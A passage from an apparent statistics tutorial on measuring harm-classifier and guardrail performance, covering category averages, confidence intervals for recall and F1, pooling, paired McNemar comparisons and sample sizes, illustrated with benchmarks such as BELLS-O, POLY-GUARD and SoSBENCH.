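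When prevalence appears to jump, Pinterest's system labels the same sample again, and policy experts review the violating items that most influence the estimate. This catches wrong labels, which distort the estimate most when they fall on items with large weights. But a correctly labelled item with a large weight can still distort the estimate by chance.

### Benchmarks without traffic

These corrections don't work for most public benchmarks, because their prompts weren't sampled from traffic and so have no inclusion probabilities. Converting the scores to an assumed prevalence, or weighting categories by how common they are, can't correct an unrepresentative mix of posts within a category, such as too many explicit threats and too few veiled ones.

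A benchmark drawn from a defined population can include the weights. Nitarach and colleagues publish a weight with every transfer, so anyone can use their 3,753 examples to estimate results for the full set of about a million. Seven language models had F1 scores between 41% and 51% without the weights, but between 0.230% and 0.253% with them. Flagging every transfer gives about the same score, 0.246%.

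A platform could publish a sample of its posts in the same way, if privacy rules allow. The weights would describe traffic only for the sampled period, so the platform would have to draw a new sample as traffic changed.

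## Averages, worst categories and rankings

A recall score averaged over 11 categories can be accurate to within two points even when no single category's score is accurate to within five points. A developer needs a different number of examples to report the average, to identify the classifier's weakest category, and to rank the classifier above a rival.

### The variance of a macro-average

The macro-average is the mean of the category scores, so every category counts equally however few examples it has. Suppose there are K categories, and category k has n_k harmful examples and a true recall of p_k. If the examples are independent, the variance of macro-averaged recall is

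(1/K²) × sum over categories of p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k

If a test set has 11 categories of 100 harmful examples each, and recall is 0.90 in all of them, the confidence interval for each category's recall has a half-width of about 6 points. The half-width for the average is only 1.8 points, because the errors partly cancel. Waibl and colleagues report a similarly narrow interval in a real evaluation, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has an overall detection rate of 89.5% on the BELLS-O input set, with an interval from 87.6% to 91.2%.

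A small category can make the average much less precise. Suppose ten categories have 200 harmful examples each and the eleventh has 10. The large categories together contribute 10 × 0.09/200 = 0.0045 to the sum of the variances, and the small one contributes 0.09/10 = 0.009. The small category therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance, although it has only 10 of the 2,010 examples. Adding ten examples to it would narrow the half-width of the average's confidence interval from 2.1 points to 1.7, while adding ten to every large category would hardly change it.

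The formula also assumes that the category scores are independent. If many texts have two labels, one missed text lowers two category scores, and the true half-width is larger than the formula gives.

### Micro-averages and failing rare categories

The micro-average pools all the examples, so each example counts equally. On the 2,010 examples its half-width is 1.3 points, clearly better than the macro-average's 2.1. But it barely responds to what happens in the smallest category:

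| Recall in the category of 10 | Micro-average | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 89.8% | 86.4% |
| 0% | 89.6% | 81.8% |

A classifier that missed every example of the rarest harm would lose less than half a percentage point of micro-averaged recall. Anglin notes that the micro-average represents the sample better but that large categories can dominate it. On a natural sample, micro-averaged recall is the share of all harmful posts that the classifier catches. When someone assembles a test set, they choose how many examples of each category to include, and those choices determine how much each category counts in the average.

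When the categories are equal in size, the two averages of recall are identical, but they can still hide low recall in some categories. GPT-5.2 averages 89.5% on BELLS-O, with 66.6% on self-harm, 64.4% on hate speech and an average of 94.8% on the other nine categories. A company that chose it as a self-harm filter based on the overall score would be using a model that missed a third of the self-harm prompts in that test.

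### Intervals for F1

The interval formulas for recall don't apply directly to F1, because F1 isn't a simple proportion. Recall is the number of harmful examples the classifier catches divided by the total number of harmful examples, which the developer knows in advance. The denominator of F1 also depends on how many benign examples the classifier wrongly flags.

Anglin tested bootstrap intervals for F1 in a simulation with 10% prevalence, so 100 texts contained only about ten harmful ones. The simulation varied true precision and true recall between 0.50 and 0.95, and drew 1,000 samples for each combination at each of many sizes from 30 to 500 texts. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval rarely contained the true F1 even 90% of the time. With 100 to 300 texts, it often still contained the true F1 less than 95% of the time.

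Anglin's remedy adds one invented example to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix before resampling. This brought coverage to about 95% in almost every condition. If a classifier catches all ten harmful texts in a sample of 100 and raises no false alarms, the ordinary bootstrap interval has zero width. With the four added examples, it runs from about 0.77 to 1.

A random sample of independent posts also allows a simpler way to get an interval for F1. Let J be TP/(TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among all posts that are harmful, flagged or both. J is a proportion, so the Wilson formula gives an interval for it, and F1 = 2J/(1 + J) converts both ends to F1. For the self-harm classifier on 10,000 random posts, F1 is typically 0.62, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.69. On 1,000 posts, the interval would be about 0.41 to 0.79.

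The shortcut doesn't hold if the builder fixed the numbers of harmful and benign examples, or if several posts come from one author. A bootstrap can handle both cases if it resamples the data the way the builder collected it. It also works for macro-averaged F1. The developer recalculates each category's F1 in every resample and averages them, which automatically accounts for texts with two labels.

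### F1 averaged over different datasets

F1 depends on the share of harmful examples, so averaging it over several datasets can mix different scales. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which ranks classifiers by the plain mean of their F1 scores on three datasets. The comparison uses 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest (about 44% harmful), 5,083 from ToxicChat (about 7% toxic) and 450 from XSTest (200 of them unsafe). XSTest contains safe prompts that sound alarming, with unsafe ones for contrast.

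Two invented classifiers show the effect. Each has the same recall and false positive rate on all three datasets:

| Classifier | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | XSTest | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.90, false positive rate 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Recall 0.80, false positive rate 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The classifier with the higher recall scores better on two datasets but worse on average, because false alarms lower its score far more on ToxicChat. The mean doesn't correspond to any particular service, so this ranking may suit a service where 7% of prompts are toxic but not one with a different mix.

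Artificial Analysis weights the datasets equally so that ToxicChat, the largest, doesn't dominate, which is a sensible aim. It also publishes each classifier's recall and the share of safe prompts it lets through. A developer can average these two rates across the datasets, then convert the averages to F1 at the prevalence of harmful prompts in their own setting.

### Chance and the worst category

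People reading a table of category scores tend to look for the lowest one. In a test set with small categories, that score is often the lowest only by chance.

Suppose a classifier has a true recall of exactly 0.90 in all 11 categories. If the scores are roughly normal, the highest and lowest of 11 will be about 3.17 standard errors apart on average:

| Harmful examples per category | Typical gap between best and worst category |
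|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points |
| 50 | 13 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

With 20 examples per category, the worst category would typically score about 78% and the best about 99%, a gap of 21 points (an exact binomial calculation gives an average gap of 20). A developer might then retrain the classifier on the apparently weak category, test it on 20 fresh examples and see recall rise to around 90%, but the same rise would have happened without the retraining.

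Before naming a worst category, a developer can check whether the categories differ by more than chance would produce. For each category, the developer squares the difference between its recall and the average, then divides by p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average recall and n is the number of harmful examples in the category. The developer then adds up the results. If 11 categories all have the same true recall, this sum exceeds 18.3 only about 5% of the time.

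For Qwen3Guard-8B on BELLS-O, the sum is about 56, so its recall clearly differs between categories. It ranges from 85% on hate speech to 100% on sexual content and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But the data can't show that hate speech is its worst category, because recall on "integrity and quality" is 88% and the two intervals, 77% to 91% and 80% to 93%, overlap almost completely.

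Waibl and colleagues use a stricter rule. They call a category a blind spot if a system scores at least 20 points below its own overall rate there. Thirty of nearly 500 combinations of system and category qualify. With 100 examples per category, a system whose true recall is 0.90 in every category would almost never show a false blind spot. With 20 per category, about 4% of such systems would show at least one. Waibl and colleagues warn that chance can decide borderline cases even with 100 examples, and one of the thirty has a gap of exactly 20.0 points.

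### The spread between categories in POLY-GUARD

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 examples in over 400 risk categories drawn from the written policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. They conclude that performance varies substantially between categories, with a standard deviation in F1 generally above 10 points. A standard deviation is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst categories. The 11 equal categories of 20 examples have a 21-point gap but a standard deviation of only 6.7 points.

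Whether 10 points is more than chance depends on the size of the categories, which differs enormously between parts of the benchmark. Kang and colleagues generated safe and unsafe examples in pairs, so about half of each category should be unsafe. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation in F1 that chance alone would produce, for classifiers with a recall of 0.50 to 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.10 to 0.20:

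| Part of the benchmark | Examples | Categories | Examples per category | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 84,412 | 104 | about 810 | about 2 points |
| Law, single requests | 2,000 | 75 | about 27 | 8 to 12 points |
| Insecure code | 734 | 35 | about 21 | 10 to 14 points |

For social media, the variation between categories is real. Variances add, so if the observed standard deviation is 10 points and chance contributes 2, the true standard deviation is √(100 − 4), or 9.8. Individual categories also differ clearly on the Instagram policies, where the average F1 of the 19 classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. For law and insecure code, however, a standard deviation of 10 points could be almost entirely due to chance.

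The social media figure is somewhat optimistic, because a language model wrote the roughly 120 examples for each policy rule, and examples for the same rule are probably correlated. If that correlation were 0.1, chance would account for up to 6 points of the standard deviation instead of 2, and the true standard deviation would still be about 8.

### Pulling small categories towards the mean

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small category's own score and replacing it with the average over all categories. The pooled estimate is

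w × (category's measured recall) + (1 − w) × (average recall)

with w = n / [n + p(1 − p)/τ²]

Here n is the number of harmful examples in the category, p is the average recall, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true recall between categories. A developer can estimate τ by subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance, as in the social media calculation.

Suppose average recall is 0.90 and τ is 5 points. Then p(1 − p)/τ² is 0.09/0.0025, or 36, and pooling has the same effect as adding 36 examples with average results to every category:

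| Harmful examples caught | Measured recall | Weight on the category's own score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.22 | 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 0.74 | 68% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 0.85 | 65% |

The adjustment is reasonable on average. A classifier with a recall of 0.90 in each of 11 categories, tested on ten examples per category, would score 6 out of 10 or worse in at least one category about 13% of the time. Someone who took every such score at face value would often be reacting to random variation.

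However, pooling can hide a real failure. If the classifier truly catches only 60% of a rare harm, the pooled estimate of 83% makes the category look nearly normal. Pooling assumes there is no reason, before seeing the scores, to expect one category to be worse than another. That is doubtful for harm classifiers, because a harm that is rare in the test set was often rare in the training data too, and the classifier may have learned it badly. Pooling therefore adjusts scores the most in the small categories, which are also the most likely to be weak.

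Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding which low scores to investigate first, but they shouldn't be used to conclude that a classifier performs well enough on a category. A developer who publishes the pooled estimate of 83% should also publish the raw result of 6 out of 10, whose Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%. Another 50 labelled examples from that category would give a more reliable estimate than either figure.

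The objection matters much less when each category has more examples. On BELLS-O, pooling would only move GPT-5.2's self-harm recall estimate from 67% to 68%, because its scores vary widely between categories and each category has many examples.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

When two classifiers run on the same harmful examples, most examples say nothing about which is better, because both classifiers catch them or both miss them. McNemar's test uses only the examples on which they disagree. Let b be the number that only classifier A catches and c the number that only classifier B catches. If the two have the same true recall, b and c should be about equal. For 25 or more disagreements, the usual statistic is

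(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the classifiers are equally good, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. When there are few disagreements, binomial probabilities for b out of b + c give an exact answer.

Waibl and colleagues used this test to compare the five systems with the highest detection rates on each of their moderation sets. These are the results for Qwen3Guard-8B, the leader on the input set, against the other four. PolyGuard-Qwen is a classifier and has nothing to do with the POLY-GUARD benchmark. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two systems were equally good:

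| Rival | Caught only by Qwen3Guard-8B | Caught only by the rival | Difference in recall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 34 | 12 | 2.0 points | 0.002 |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 29 | 9 | 1.8 points | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | 46 | 25 | 1.9 points | 0.018 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 40 | 23 | 1.5 points | 0.044 |

Granite Guardian is slightly closer to the leader, Qwen3Guard-8B, than Ministral is, but there is stronger evidence that it is worse than the leader. It disagrees with Qwen3Guard-8B on only 38 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, compared with 71 for Ministral, so the measured difference is less noisy.

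The 95% interval for the difference between Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard-Qwen runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points when their scores are paired by prompt. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of prompts would widen the interval to between 0 and 4 points, and each system would then need nearly three times as many prompts to match the paired interval's precision. Readers can't make the paired comparison when a benchmark publishes only total scores, but they could if it published each system's verdict on each example.

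### How many examples a paired test needs

Let ψ (psi) be the share of harmful examples on which two classifiers disagree and δ (delta) the true difference in recall. The number of harmful examples needed is about

n = [z√ψ + z′√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

where z is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z′ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the classifiers disagree on 15% of examples and differ by five points, n is about 470.

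A developer who compares two classifiers in each of 11 categories runs 11 tests. If the classifiers were equally good everywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 43% (assuming independent tests). The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each test becomes 0.45%, z rises to 2.84, and the requirement rises to about 810 harmful examples per category. The table gives the numbers for a difference of five points at other rates of disagreement:

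| Share of examples on which the classifiers disagree | One test | Each of 11 categories, with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 190 | 320 |
| 10% | 310 | 540 |
| 15% | 470 | 810 |
| 22% | 690 | 1,190 |

The bottom row shows how many examples two classifiers with recalls of 0.90 and 0.85 would need if their mistakes were unrelated. Classifiers that tend to miss the same posts need fewer examples. Before labelling any posts, a developer can estimate the disagreement rate by running both classifiers on suspicious posts and counting how often their verdicts differ, though benign posts among them will slightly distort the estimate.

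Eleven categories with 810 examples each contain nearly 9,000 harmful examples in total. With 100 examples per category, as in BELLS-O, and two classifiers that disagree on 15% of them, a single test reliably detects only differences of about 11 points, or 14 points after correcting for eleven comparisons. A developer who cares about one category can avoid the correction by choosing that category before looking at the results.

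Rare failures are harder still to compare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers two chatbots that give harmful responses to 1% and 0.5% of test prompts. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each chatbot, even with a one-sided test. A test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Kaur concludes that comparing two systems is harder than showing that one system's rate is below 1%, which takes only 299 prompts if none of them gets a harmful response.

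Those figures treat the two chatbots' results as separate samples. If both chatbots answer the same prompts, about 1,350 prompts would be enough in the best case, where the safer chatbot fails only on prompts that the other also fails. Comparing real systems will usually take a number of prompts between the two figures.

### The leading systems in BELLS-O

Waibl and colleagues made ten pairwise comparisons among the five leading systems on each set, so their Bonferroni threshold was 0.005. On the input set, Qwen3Guard-8B was significantly better than PolyGuard-Qwen and Granite Guardian, and no other pair differed significantly. On the output set, which tests whether systems recognise harmful chatbot responses, none of the ten pairs differed significantly, although detection rates ranged from 94.3% to 96.1%.

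These verdicts depend on the number of comparisons. Without the correction, Qwen3Guard-8B would have beaten all four of its rivals on the input set. If Waibl and colleagues had tested all 276 pairs among the 24 systems, the threshold would have been about 0.0002, and none of its leads would have met it. They tested only the leaders because differences of one or two points on about 1,000 prompts rarely pass such a strict test. That seems a fair choice, since few buyers want to know how the lower-ranked systems compare with each other.

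"No significant difference" doesn't mean that two systems are equally good. The uncorrected interval for Qwen3Guard-8B's lead over gpt-oss-120b runs from 0.1 to 3.0 points. With 1,100 prompts and that pair's disagreement rate, the corrected test has 80% power only for differences of about 2.6 points or more. To claim two systems are equivalent, a developer has to decide how large a difference would matter and then show the whole interval lies within that limit.

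Systems that tie overall can also differ sharply in one category. Ministral 3B caught 96% of the self-harm prompts in the input set (interval 90% to 98%) and Granite Guardian caught 81% (72% to 87%), so the intervals don't overlap. A buyer who mainly needs a self-harm filter has good reason to look at Ministral first, although it flags more benign prompts (1.7%, against 0.3% for Granite Guardian).

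### Rankings from small samples

When systems are far apart, a ranking takes far fewer examples than accurate scores do. Suppose one classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a rival is worse by the amount in the table. These are the harmful examples needed for the better one to score strictly higher 95% of the time, if the two make their mistakes independently:

| Rival's recall | Harmful examples needed |
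|---|---|
| 0.60 | about 14 |
| 0.80 | about 80 |
| 0.85 | about 255 |
| 0.88 | about 1,370 |

With 80 examples, a developer can fairly safely rank a classifier with 0.90 recall above one with 0.80, even without knowing either recall to within five points. Halving the gap between the classifiers requires roughly four times as many examples, or slightly fewer.

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares results from a large test set and a smaller one, although it ranks chatbots rather than harm classifiers. The full set has 3,000 requests for dangerous scientific help, 500 in each of six domains such as chemistry and pharmacology, and measures how often a chatbot's response breaks safety policy. The smaller set, SoSBench-Lite, is a random sample of 50 prompts per domain. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.997, and rankings at 0.990.

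The chatbots' scores were very far apart, which explains most of this. On the full set, the share of responses that broke policy ranged from 10.6% to 87.8% across 26 models, with a standard deviation of about 26 points, while the chance error on 300 prompts is about 2.5 points. From those two figures, a simple calculation gives an expected correlation of about 0.996 between the scores. If the systems were instead as close together as the leaders in BELLS-O, with recalls around 94% and a true standard deviation of one point, scores on 300 examples would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true recalls. Using 1,100 examples would raise it only to about 0.8 (again assuming independent mistakes).

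Rank correlation can also be high when many models are slightly out of order. If 26 models form 13 pairs of neighbours and every pair swaps places, the rank correlation is still 0.991. SoSBench-Lite can reliably separate the safest chatbots from the least safe, but a buyer choosing between two neighbours would learn little from it. The full set has the same problem with models whose scores are even closer. Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Deepseek-V3 scored 80.3%, 79.9% and 79.8% on it, and Jiang and colleagues give each score a 90% interval of about 1.2 points either way.

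The overall ranking also draws on all 300 prompts, so it doesn't show that 50 are enough for one domain. OpenAI's o4-mini broke policy on 46% of the medical prompts in the full set. In two later experiments with SoSBench-Lite, it broke policy on 20% and 36% of the medical prompts in baseline runs without any attack. With 50 prompts the half-width is about 14 points, so chance can explain the drop from 46% to 36% but is unlikely to explain the drop to 20%. The experiments may also have used different settings. The full set has 500 prompts per domain, which narrows the half-width for a single domain's score to about 4 points.
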